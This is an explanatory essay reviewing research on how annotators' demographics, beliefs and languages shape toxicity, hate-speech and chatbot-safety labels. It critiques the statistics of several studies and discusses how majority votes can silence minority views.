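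Differences between countries are wider. Most participants on Prolific, a platform academics use to recruit people for studies, live in OECD countries, and its list of supported countries excludes India, Kenya and Nigeria. Of the people who rated warmth and competence, 86% were born in the United States or Britain. Commercial labelling is often done elsewhere. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes technology companies in the Northern hemisphere outsourcing it to Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) surveyed 911 data workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela and found them highly educated and often poor. A classifier may therefore learn from labellers who live in a different country from the people whose posts it classifies, such as Venezuelan graduates labelling American posts or Americans labelling Nigerian comments.

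Dataset builders usually don't report which groups were outvoted. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract what 1,603 language-technology papers reported about 2,667 labelling tasks. The papers reported where the annotators came from for 90% of the tasks, but how well they knew the language for only 24%. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech reported language ability only slightly more often. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, gave no information about annotators' demographics. Builders of nine datasets discarded the items on which annotators disagreed, so those datasets contain no record of the disagreement either.

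### Agreement with the majority, annotator by annotator

Prabhakaran and colleagues re-analysed three datasets that had kept the separate labels.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Labels | Average labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 | 3.1 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 | 4.2 |
| Emotion | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 | 3.6 |

They turned these into eight yes-or-no tasks: whether a text was hateful, whether it was positive, and whether it expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. For each text they took the label that at least half the panel had chosen. Then they gave every annotator an agreement score, Cohen's kappa, over the texts that person had labelled:

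κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the annotator matched the majority label, and p_e is how often the two would match by chance. Suppose the majority finds disgust in 10 of 100 comments and an annotator also finds it in 10, but only 4 comments are in both sets. They agree on 88 comments and would agree on 82 by chance, so the score is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

For joy, most annotators agreed with the majority label to a similar degree. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 for sentiment. The majority label thus represents about a third of the annotators poorly on both tasks. The problem is somewhat less serious than these scores make it look, because kappa penalizes disagreement heavily when a label is rare. The annotator in the example matched the majority on 88% of comments but had a kappa of only 0.33.

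Only the sentiment dataset recorded annotators' demographics, so Prabhakaran and colleagues could test only there whether the poorly represented annotators belonged to particular groups. White annotators had an average score of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between political groups, where moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38.

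The racial gap of 0.05 is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation is 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen White annotator would outscore a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested race, sex and politics separately, and the overall test for race gave p = 0.02. Multiplying by three, the simplest correction for running three tests, raises this to 0.06, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

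The race test has 2,387 within-group degrees of freedom, which for three groups means it used 2,390 scores, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators. This difference is unexplained. If some people were counted more than once, the true p-value is larger than the reported one.

The method probably hides some of the difference, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. If three people all answered by tossing a coin, each would match the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5 when it should be 0. With five people, kappa would be 0.38. Counting the annotator's own vote raises everyone's score, probably most for those who often disagree with the others. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the *other* annotators would avoid the problem. Reducing a five-point sentiment scale to positive or not positive may have hidden more of the difference, since two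 groups can agree that a text is negative but disagree about how strongly.

Nobody tested why the gap exists. Black annotators may have read some texts differently and been outvoted, or the groups may have received different texts. The texts came from a study of age-related bias, but Prabhakaran and colleagues did not include age among the attributes they tested.

### Language, age and sex in the Wikipedia data

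The differences are easier to see among people who labelled comments from English Wikipedia. About ten workers on Crowdflower, another market for small paid jobs, judged each comment in three datasets, one each for personal attacks, aggression and toxicity. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* compares how often different groups flagged comments, using only comments that both groups had labelled, so the gaps can't come from one group receiving nastier comments.

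| Annotators | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 20.0% | 23.2% | 16.9% |
| Non-native speakers | 14.4% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Over 30 | 18.5% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Under 30 | 15.8% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Women | 18.7% | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Men | 16.0% | 17.7% | 12.1% |
| Below bachelor's degree | 17.6% | 20.3% | 15.2% |
| Bachelor's degree or above | 15.8% | 17.6% | 12.6% |

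The two groups in each pair rank in the same order in all three datasets. The largest difference is by language, with native speakers flagging about 43% more comments as toxic than non-native speakers.

The study then measured how many of the comments flagged by the majority each annotator also flagged (sensitivity), and how many of the comments passed by the majority each annotator also passed (specificity). Age had a significant effect on both measures in all three datasets. Language did too, except on sensitivity in the toxicity dataset. Sex had a significant effect on specificity in all three datasets, but on sensitivity only in the toxicity dataset. Education had no significant effect on either measure, despite the gaps in the table. The test considered all four attributes together, so part of the education gap may be due to differences in language or age.

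These results don't show who was outvoted. Annotators who flag more tend to be outvoted on comments that the panel passes, and those who flag less on comments that it removes. Which happens more often depends on who is on the panels. If most of a panel are non-native speakers, they can outvote the one person who understood an insult. I think this is an ordinary labelling error caused by missing knowledge, and a language test at recruitment might fix it. The gaps between men and women, or between older and younger annotators, are harder to explain as failures to understand English.

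Annotators' politics made little difference to sentiment labels but does matter in some other tasks. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers social media content about American elections, found that annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label content as hate speech. The association between ideology and hate speech labels had a Cramér's V of 0.17, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. On a mostly liberal panel, conservatives would be the ones outvoted when they labeled content as hate speech, so which groups are outvoted may depend on the task.

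### Measuring polarisation inside groups

Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose women find only the first of two comments toxic and men find only the second toxic. Each group flags half the comments, so their rates match even though they disagree about both. *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) introduced a measure called apunim that avoids this by working comment by comment.

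It starts from a score for how polarised a set of ratings is. If the ratings form a single hump, with most people near one value and fewer further away, the score is 0. If they split into separate peaks, it approaches 1. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos kept only comments that scored above 0.2 and had annotators from more than one group. For each group they then did the following:

1. Compute the polarisation among that group's own ratings of each comment, and average it over all the comments. Call this P_obs.
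2. Divide each comment's ratings at random into sets of the same sizes as the real groups, 100 times over, and average the polarisation inside those sets. Call this P_apr.
3. Compute apunim = (P_obs − P_apr) / (1 − P_apr).

If random sets have an average polarisation of 0.4 and a group's own ratings have 0.2, the group scores (0.2 − 0.4) / 0.6, or −0.33. Its members agree with each other more than randomly chosen people do, so group membership explains some of the split. To test significance, the method scores the random sets the same way and uses a t-test, corrected for testing many groups, to check whether the real group's score differs from theirs.

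The paper takes a positive score to mean that a group agrees internally and disagrees with others, but its own formula gives such a group a negative score. The software's documentation confirms the negative sign with an example in apunim's *Usage Examples*, where two groups rate the same comments at opposite ends of a five-point scale and score −1.35 and −1.78. The paper also says that scores cannot fall below −1, but they can when P_apr is above one half. The findings below follow the formula, so they reverse several of the paper's conclusions.

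Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied the measure to four datasets. The Kumar dataset has 106,035 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, and the analysis used a sample of 20,000 comments. The Sap dataset has 626 posts, each rated for hate speech by five or six people. DICES-350 and DICES-990 contain chatbot conversations judged by large pools of raters assembled for the purpose, and the analysis used their ratings for racial and other bias.

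In all four, at least one racial or ethnic group's score differed significantly from chance, and in the three hate speech datasets race was the strongest factor. Yet the direction changes from one to another:

| Dataset | More united than random sets | More divided than random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sap | Black (−0.30) | White (0.14) |
| DICES-350 | Black (−0.04) | Asian (0.07) |
| DICES-990 | Latino (−0.13), White (−0.12) | Black (0.09), other (0.08) |
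| Kumar | White (−0.04) | none significant |

The Sap result would make sense if Black annotators agreed on how to read certain posts that divided everyone else. In DICES-990, however, Black raters disagreed with one another more than chance would predict. Outside the Sap data the scores are small, and they are statistically significant partly because each is based on thousands of ratings.

In the Kumar data, scores rise steadily from −0.08 for people to whom religion is unimportant to 0.05 for people to whom it is very important. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that very religious annotators agree with one another and differ from the rest, but going by the formula, the sign of the scores means that the irreligious are more united.

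I have further reservations about these figures because the estimates became stable only at about 20 ratings per comment, and the Sap and Kumar datasets have five or six. The paper's appendix also gives some groups different scores from the main results, including 0.0004 instead of 0.14 for White annotators in Sap.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found polarisation that no grouping explains on most comments, and they attribute it to the task, the instructions or chance. They don't report what share of the total polarisation is unexplained, so it could be a tenth or most of it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that age was an especially strong predictor of ratings in the same Kumar data where apunim showed no significant age effect. Both results can be right, since older people might give higher ratings on average without agreeing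 more among themselves.

For the same reason, apunim doesn't measure outvoting. A group whose members agree with each other can be in the majority, and a large one usually will be. To find out whether a group was outvoted, one would also have to compare its ratings with the aggregated labels.

### Groups too small to count

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) re-analysed HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators sorted posts into hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts. In the test set they disagreed on 68% of the posts with the final label "offensive" and 36% of those labelled "normal". Without information about the annotators, these figures can't show whether the outvoted labels came from one social group or were spread across all of them.

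When a dataset records annotators' demographics, the smallest groups usually drop out of the analysis. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded any group with fewer than 50 annotators, which removed two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and one non-binary annotator. The exclusion was reasonable, because one non-binary person's labels can't show whether other non-binary people judge sentiment the same way. Annotators in that dataset labelled 40 texts each on average, which is only enough to learn something about how that one person judges it.

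A rough calculation shows how many people a comparison needs. Suppose a group's true average agreement score is 0.05 below everyone else's, as Black annotators' was, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.26. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

7.85 × (0.26 / 0.05)² ≈ 212

members of the group, even with an unlimited number of other annotators to compare them with. If the group is 1% of the pool, the pool must have about 21,000 people. With exactly 50 members, a study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.10, twice the one that Prabhakaran and colleagues found. "No significant difference" for a small group therefore says very little.

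Counting ratings instead of people can make a tiny group look larger than it is. According to apunim's *Module Documentation*, the number reported beside each score is the number of ratings. In the appendix's results for the Kumar data, transgender annotators have the highest score of any group, a statistically significant 0.53, but it is based on 31 ratings, which could come from a handful of people. The paper's discussion also gives transgender annotators a score of −0.09, which its table assigns to people who are *not* transgender.

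Combining attributes shrinks the groups further. The Kumar data contain 2,535 combinations of demographic traits. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) lists annotators by sex, age, race, education and region, and many combinations had four people or fewer even after the rarest were removed. For example, four of the annotators who labelled the English texts were Black women over 45 from Africa with a bachelor's degree. Merging them into "women" or "Black annotators" makes the group large enough to analyse, but its average then mostly reflects other people's labels.

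Publishing more detail about annotators isn't always possible, because describing a very small group can identify its members. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three nationals of each country annotate that country's comments. It reports background only by country team and leaves out sensitive characteristics, because readers might otherwise identify individual annotators. This protects the annotators, but it also means readers cannot check whose judgements the majority vote removed.

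Annotation records can only show groups that researchers asked about. None of these studies reports Roma as a racial category. A Roma annotator who flagged "There goes the neighbourhood" and was outvoted would appear in the data as White or "other", if at all, and no re-analysis could identify them as Roma. Researchers who want to study such a group's judgements have to recruit its members deliberately.

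## Studies that gave the same items to different groups

Annotation records seldom show why two groups label differently, because the groups may have received different texts. Some researchers avoid this problem by recruiting people from particular groups and giving each group the same items.

### Three pools, 25,500 comments

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, formed three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. A recruitment company gave candidates a 50-question test on toxic language, required 75% correct answers and kept the best scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about Black or LGBTQ people to avoid teaching raters the answers to the study's own question.

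Each pool then rated the same 25,500 comments from a defunct commenting platform for news sites. A third of the comments mentioned Black people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Every comment received five ratings from each pool, 382,500 in all. Raters judged toxicity on a four-point scale from "very toxic" (−2) to "not toxic" (1), and answered separate questions about identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

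Goyal and colleagues compared the pools by their odds of applying each label, meaning the probability of applying it divided by the probability of not applying it. An odds ratio below 1 means that the control pool was less likely than the other pool to apply the label.

| Label | Control against LGBTQ pool | Control against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
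| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would put the control pool at 19.3%. Even the largest difference, for threats, would mean 1.4% in the control pool against 2% among African American raters. The differences are statistically significant mainly because there are so many ratings. The overall test has only three degrees of freedom, so the regression can't have allowed separately for each rater's habits, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

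The ratios near 1 hide disagreement in both directions. The African American and control pools' average toxicity scores differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools' on 12.5%. In each comparison, the two pools were about equally likely to give the harsher score. Of the comments with differences this large, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of those on which the averages matched exactly.

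One contested comment hinted that a news story had deliberately left out that a killer was Black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and no control rater did. Another sarcastically predicted that people would call a man who had shot two policemen mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters called that one toxic, and no African American rater did. If those votes reflected the two groups exactly, random panels of five from a pool that is 13% African American would, by majority vote, flag the first comment less than 2% of the time and the second more than 98% of the time, so moderation based on their votes would usually leave up an insinuation about Black people and take down a complaint about racism.

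The real split on these two comments is surely less extreme, because Goyal and colleagues chose them from the hundred most contested, where chance exaggerates differences. Chance may also explain many of the other contested comments, since each average comes from only five people. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five from the same pool would differ by at least a point on over a tenth of comments. The actual standard deviation is probably smaller, because raters found few of the comments toxic, but a second control panel would be needed to show how much of the 12% is due to chance. The 71% has a similar weakness, because comments about identity may be harder to judge, and any two panels will differ more on harder comments.

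### Models trained on each pool's ratings

Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, on each of the three pools' ratings. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test set | Control model | LGBTQ model | African American model |
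|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a published set of hate speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, from the same source as the training data | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ model came first on two test sets and last on the third, while the African American model came last on those two and first on the third. These scores measure agreement with the test sets' labels, which did not come from specially recruited groups. A low score may therefore mean only that a pool of raters disagreed with the people who labelled the test set. Because only one model was trained per pool, some of the gaps could also come from random variation in training.

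Goyal and colleagues present the results as evidence that a small dataset from specialised raters can beat a much larger ordinary one. They base this on a comparison with Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scored only 0.664 on HateCheck. But the control model also beat Perspective on HateCheck, so the raters' identity can't be the main reason for the difference.

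The evidence is clearer for particular words. The control model had trouble ranking harmless comments that contained "gay", "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim" below toxic comments without those words. The LGBTQ model did better on all four, though only slightly on "gay". The African American model did better on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer", so ratings from one marginalised group evidently don't substitute for another's. Some individual scores also differed widely between models. For example, the control model gave 0.520 to a comment whose author supported LGBT rights and objected to calling gay marriage a sin, while the LGBTQ model gave it 0.115. A moderation system with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore remove the comment if it used the control model but not if it used the LGBTQ model.

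### Experience, politics and belief

Goyal and colleagues compared whole pools of raters, which can't show which of the raters' characteristics matter. A much larger survey by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, is better suited to that. They asked 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate batches of 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each of 107,620 comments. (At 20 comments per person, they could have covered only about 69,000 comments, so some probably took the survey more than once.) The groups didn't all rate identical comments, but the batches were random, so no group should have received systematically nastier ones.

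Only 15% of the comments got the same rating from all five people. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for people to whom it was unimportant, 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. For people who had witnessed such content, the odds were 0.78 times as high as for those who had not, which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be due to desensitisation. However, they asked about these experiences after the rating task, and reading twenty unpleasant comments may have affected which experiences people remembered or counted.

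Controlling for experience of harassment probably also understates the difference between LGBTQ people and everyone else. LGBTQ people suffer more harassment, so some of their additional flagging is counted as an effect of harassment rather than of being LGBTQ.

Conservatives and liberals barely differed in this survey, with a ratio of 1.02. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found large political differences because they looked at each kind of post separately. They gave 641 Americans the same 15 posts, of which five disparaged Black people, five contained swearing but insulted nobody, and five were in African American English. The participants then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

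Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative participants (−0.37). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm tended to give higher ratings (0.45). Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The gap between women and men was 0.32 standard deviations. In groups of equal size, either gap would correspond to a correlation of about 0.15.

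The link with racist beliefs arises partly because the scale and the posts overlap. The scale counts denial of racial inequality as a racist belief, and one of the posts dismissed anti-Black racism as no big deal. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to find it offensive. Even so, a panel with the right racial mix can still judge such posts inoffensive if its members share the opinions in them.

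The political difference was reversed for swearing. Conservatives found the vulgar posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.17), as did people who value tradition (0.25). These opposite tendencies may cancel out in a mixture of posts, which could explain why Kumar and colleagues found no difference between conservatives and liberals.

Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find African American English more offensive than Black raters did. They found no significant difference, but with only about 83 Black participants, the study was too small to rule out a gap as large as the one for anti-Black posts. Conservative raters and those who scored higher on racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the dialect posts racist, although both correlations were below 0.1.

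The second study was more like ordinary annotation. Each of 571 posts went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters, from a pool of 173. Ratings were still linked to raters' beliefs, but more weakly, perhaps because a single question replaced each questionnaire. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and the difference was clearer this time.

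### Chatbot safety and overlapping groups

Studies that record only a few traits can compare men with women or Black people with White people, but they easily miss differences that appear only when traits are combined. The DICES datasets have enough ratings per conversation to compare such combinations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and asked raters to judge its last reply. For DICES-350, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If any answer was "yes", the reply counted as unsafe. The researchers then dropped 19 people who had rushed or had given the same answer throughout. The remaining 104 were 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

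In-house safety experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of all conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the total, and the reverse happened on 4%. A majority vote of a carefully balanced crowd would therefore have let through many replies that the experts rejected.

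Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one exchange in which a tester proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait for the tester's return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. At those rates, a majority of five randomly chosen raters would label it unsafe 84% of the time if all five were Black and 25% of the time if all five were White.

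To look beyond single examples, Homan and colleagues pooled both datasets, 101,286 ratings by 252 people from the United States and India, and fitted multilevel models. In simplified form, the rating that person i gives conversation j is

rating = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + error.

Here α is the general level, αᵢ is that person's own strictness and γⱼ is how bad the conversation is. Each X indicates whether the rater belongs to a group, such as women or Black raters, and its β estimates the group's effect. Separating these parts keeps one very strict rater or one shocking conversation from being mistaken for a group difference. The intersectional version adds a term for each combination of race with sex, age, education and the phase of data collection, so the estimate for Black women, for instance, can differ from the sum of the estimates for Black people and for women.

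Race alone made no clear difference, except for a leftover category of seven people. Homan and colleagues estimated an 89% chance that men and women differ at all, but only a 38% chance that the difference is large. Differences were clearer for combinations of race and gender. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a reply unsafe, while South Asian women were much more likely than White raters of either sex to withhold a "safe" rating. White women also reported more risks than White men. Homan and colleagues call these effects strong, which is true for those groups, but across the whole dataset, adding the combinations raised the share of variation that the recorded characteristics explain only from 28.1% to 29.7%.

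The results for age are more confusing. In the text, the paper reports 35% fewer "safe" ratings for each older generation, but according to the caption of the matching plot, "unsafe" ratings decrease with age. Both could be true only if older raters chose "unsure" much more often.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used DICES-350 to measure how far members of a group agree with one another and how far they agree with everyone else. They corrected both measures for chance and divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that the group has a shared view of its own. To test significance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a result at least as extreme.

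| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 (not significant) |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 (not significant) |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White raters look unremarkable as a group only because the men agree with one another and the women don't. An analysis by race alone or by sex alone would miss this difference. Neither age nor sex was significant by itself. The lowest ratio, for Asian women, is based on nine people, so one or two unusual raters could have produced it.

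Which group agrees most also depends on the statistic. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among White raters when they counted how many raters picked the most popular answer, but among Latino raters when they corrected for chance. White men rated replies "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", so many of their matches may be due to chance.

### Replies that only some groups called unsafe

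Knowing that groups disagree doesn't tell a developer what they disagree about. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out the rules behind the DICES-350 ratings from the ratings alone. The method has three steps:

1. List features that a conversation may contain, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or "model: changing the subject", and have a language model mark which ones occur in each conversation.
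2. Take the majority label within each group, for example all Millennial raters, and fit rules that predict when the group says "unsafe". Each rule is a combination of features, and a match with any one rule is enough.
3. Compare two groups' rules, and check whether the rules that only one group has apply to the conversations that only that group called unsafe.

Some of the disagreement came from misunderstanding. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the tester had said something vile, although the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply. Others objected to replies that changed the subject without rejecting a harmful remark, a case the guidelines didn't settle.

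Other disagreements were between age or education groups. In one conversation the tester insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the chatbot's reply unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. College graduates tended to rate a reply recommending tea for a cough as unsafe, apparently because they took it as medical advice, while raters with less education considered it safe.

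Oesterling and colleagues compared each group with the majority of all raters. For most groups, they found rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe and the majority called safe. The rules captured fewer such conversations for women, White raters, college graduates and Generation Z, which were the largest groups in their categories and so had the most influence on the majority.

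These rules are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings. The two examples above each describe a single conversation, and 350 conversations are few for learning rules that combine three or four features. The analysis also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. In a small group, one person who always gives the same answer can shift the majority. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using the rules to predict what any individual will think.

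The method can also detect only one kind of outvoting. Its rules can mark a reply as unsafe but never as safe, so it misses cases where a smaller group considers a reply harmless but the majority considers it harmful. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that the system flags whatever any group considers harmful. For the comments in Goyal and colleagues' study, that would keep the control pool's objections to complaints about racism and add everyone else's objections.

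### Raters in 21 countries

The GRASP paper also covers a cross-country dataset, D3. Its 4,309 raters came from 21 countries in eight regions, with roughly 500 from each region. They rated 4,554 social media posts for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and every post had at least three raters from each region.

Regional groups had more distinct views than the racial groups in DICES. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. The Arab countries, Latin America and Oceania had ratios between 1.14 and 1.18. Raters from the Indian cultural sphere (1.04) and the Sinosphere, meaning China and its cultural neighbours (1.00), agreed with outsiders about as much as with one another.

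Regional figures can hide differences within a region. Sinosphere raters over 50 had a ratio of 2.2, although Sinosphere raters as a whole had almost no distinct view. Across D3 as a whole, raters under 30 agreed with each other somewhat more than average, and those between 30 and 50 less so. People who identified as neither men nor women had a ratio of 2.17, but there were only 41 of them across all eight regions, which means few posts can have had two such raters to compare.

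These ratios suggest that labels can change when people in one region label another region's posts, and that agreement among such annotators may reflect a regional standard rather than accuracy. They don't show which region flags more or which would be outvoted.

### How large the differences are

The studies report their results on different scales. Odds ratios can be roughly compared by converting each to the share of comments a group would flag if the comparison group flagged 20%.

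| Raters | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share they would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important (Kumar and colleagues) | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ (Kumar and colleagues) | Not LGBTQ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Past target of toxic content (Kumar and colleagues) | Never a target | 1.48 | 27% |
| Aged 18 to 24 (Kumar and colleagues) | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 24% |
| Racial or ethnic minority (Kumar and colleagues) | Non-minority | 1.13 | 22% |
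| LGBTQ (Goyal and colleagues) | Control pool | 1.04 | 21% |
| Conservative (Kumar and colleagues) | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |
| African American (Goyal and colleagues) | Control pool | 1.01 (not significant) | 20% |
| Women (Kumar and colleagues) | Men | 0.95 (not significant) | 19% |

Sexuality has one of the largest effects in Kumar and colleagues' study and almost none in Goyal and colleagues' study. The recruitment test probably explains part of this difference, because Goyal and colleagues' raters had all shown that they could apply a given definition of toxicity, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked people for their own opinion. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech guidelines, detailed rules brought annotators' answers much closer together, and a test may have a similar effect.

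The effects of age and sex also vary between studies. Among the people who labelled Wikipedia comments, women flagged more than men, and people over 30 flagged more than those under 30. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, women and men didn't differ significantly, and younger people flagged more. The effect of a trait seems to depend on the material, the question and the other traits in the analysis, so a developer can't apply an effect measured in one dataset to another.

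Differences within groups are much larger than any of these differences between groups. In Sap and colleagues' first study, race accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, politics for 14% and racist beliefs for 26%. Black raters and white raters each disagreed among themselves far more than the two groups' averages differed. In DICES-350, white raters agreed with one another slightly less than they agreed with everyone else, after correcting for chance.

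Kumar and colleagues looked for the Perspective score above which comments should be hidden, first for everyone together, then for each demographic group and finally for each person. Separate thresholds for groups improved accuracy by at most 20.6%, with age groups gaining most, while personal thresholds improved it by 86%, from 0.37 to 0.68. The 86% is misleading because only 35% of the flags were right under the shared threshold, so hiding nothing would have been more accurate. The researchers also seem to have fitted and scored each personal threshold on the same twenty or so ratings, which inflates its accuracy. It is still plausible that personal thresholds help more than group ones, since the other studies found wide variation within groups.

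Small group differences can still cause harm. A difference that explains 2% of the variation across all posts can decide the label on a particular kind of post, as with the lynching tree. And because group membership explains so little of the variation, recruiting one or two members of a group gives a poor sample of the group's range of opinion.

### Groups the studies leave out

The evidence is strongest for comparisons of Black and white Americans, men and women, and liberals and conservatives. For LGBTQ people, it comes mostly from two American studies, both of which treat gay, bisexual and transgender people as one group. Kumar and colleagues found that non-binary people had lower odds of flagging a comment than men (odds ratio 0.71), but the result wasn't significant and non-binary people were only 1% of the sample. Homan and colleagues, who used the DICES dataset, believe they are the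 first to study Indigenous raters as a separate group. There were ten raters in this group, which covered American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans.

None of these analyses compares disabled raters with others, so they can't show whether non-disabled majorities miss insults that disabled people recognise. Older people are included but poorly represented. Goyal and colleagues recruited nobody over 35, and only 3% of Kumar and colleagues' participants were 65 or more. DICES-350 puts its 27 oldest raters into a single category that starts with Generation X, people then in their forties. D3 has about 800 raters over 50, more than any of these studies except Kumar and colleagues' survey, but it groups them all together, so a 52-year-old can't be distinguished from an 80-year-old.

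The studies also cover religion poorly. Kumar and colleagues asked raters how important religion was to them but not which religion they followed, so they could not compare Muslim, Jewish and Christian raters. All the studies used material in English, including D3, which had people in 21 countries judge posts. Speakers of smaller languages could take part only if they read English, and the results don't show how groups differ in judging posts in languages such as Yoruba, Quechua or Romani.

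## What classifiers learn from aggregated labels

Disagreement among annotators affects users only if the trained classifier reflects it. A classifier learns patterns that connect words to labels, so training can average out errors that follow no pattern, but it can also spread a consistent bias to posts that the annotators judged fairly.

### Dialect, from label to prediction

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced a bias against one dialect from the labels in two sets of Twitter posts to a classifier's predictions. The Davidson dataset contains 24,783 posts found by searching Twitter for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. At least three workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the Founta dataset, five workers per post sorted 99,996 posts into hateful, abusive, spam or none. Sap and colleagues estimated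 the dialect of each post from its words, using a program trained on 60 million posts and census data to recognise words typical of Black and of white neighbourhoods.

Posts worded more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and checked its errors on posts not used in training.

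| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The percentages are shares of the posts that the workers had not given that label. Of the dialect posts that the workers had not labelled offensive, the Davidson classifier called almost half offensive. The table does not measure the workers' own bias, because their labels also decide which posts count as harmless.

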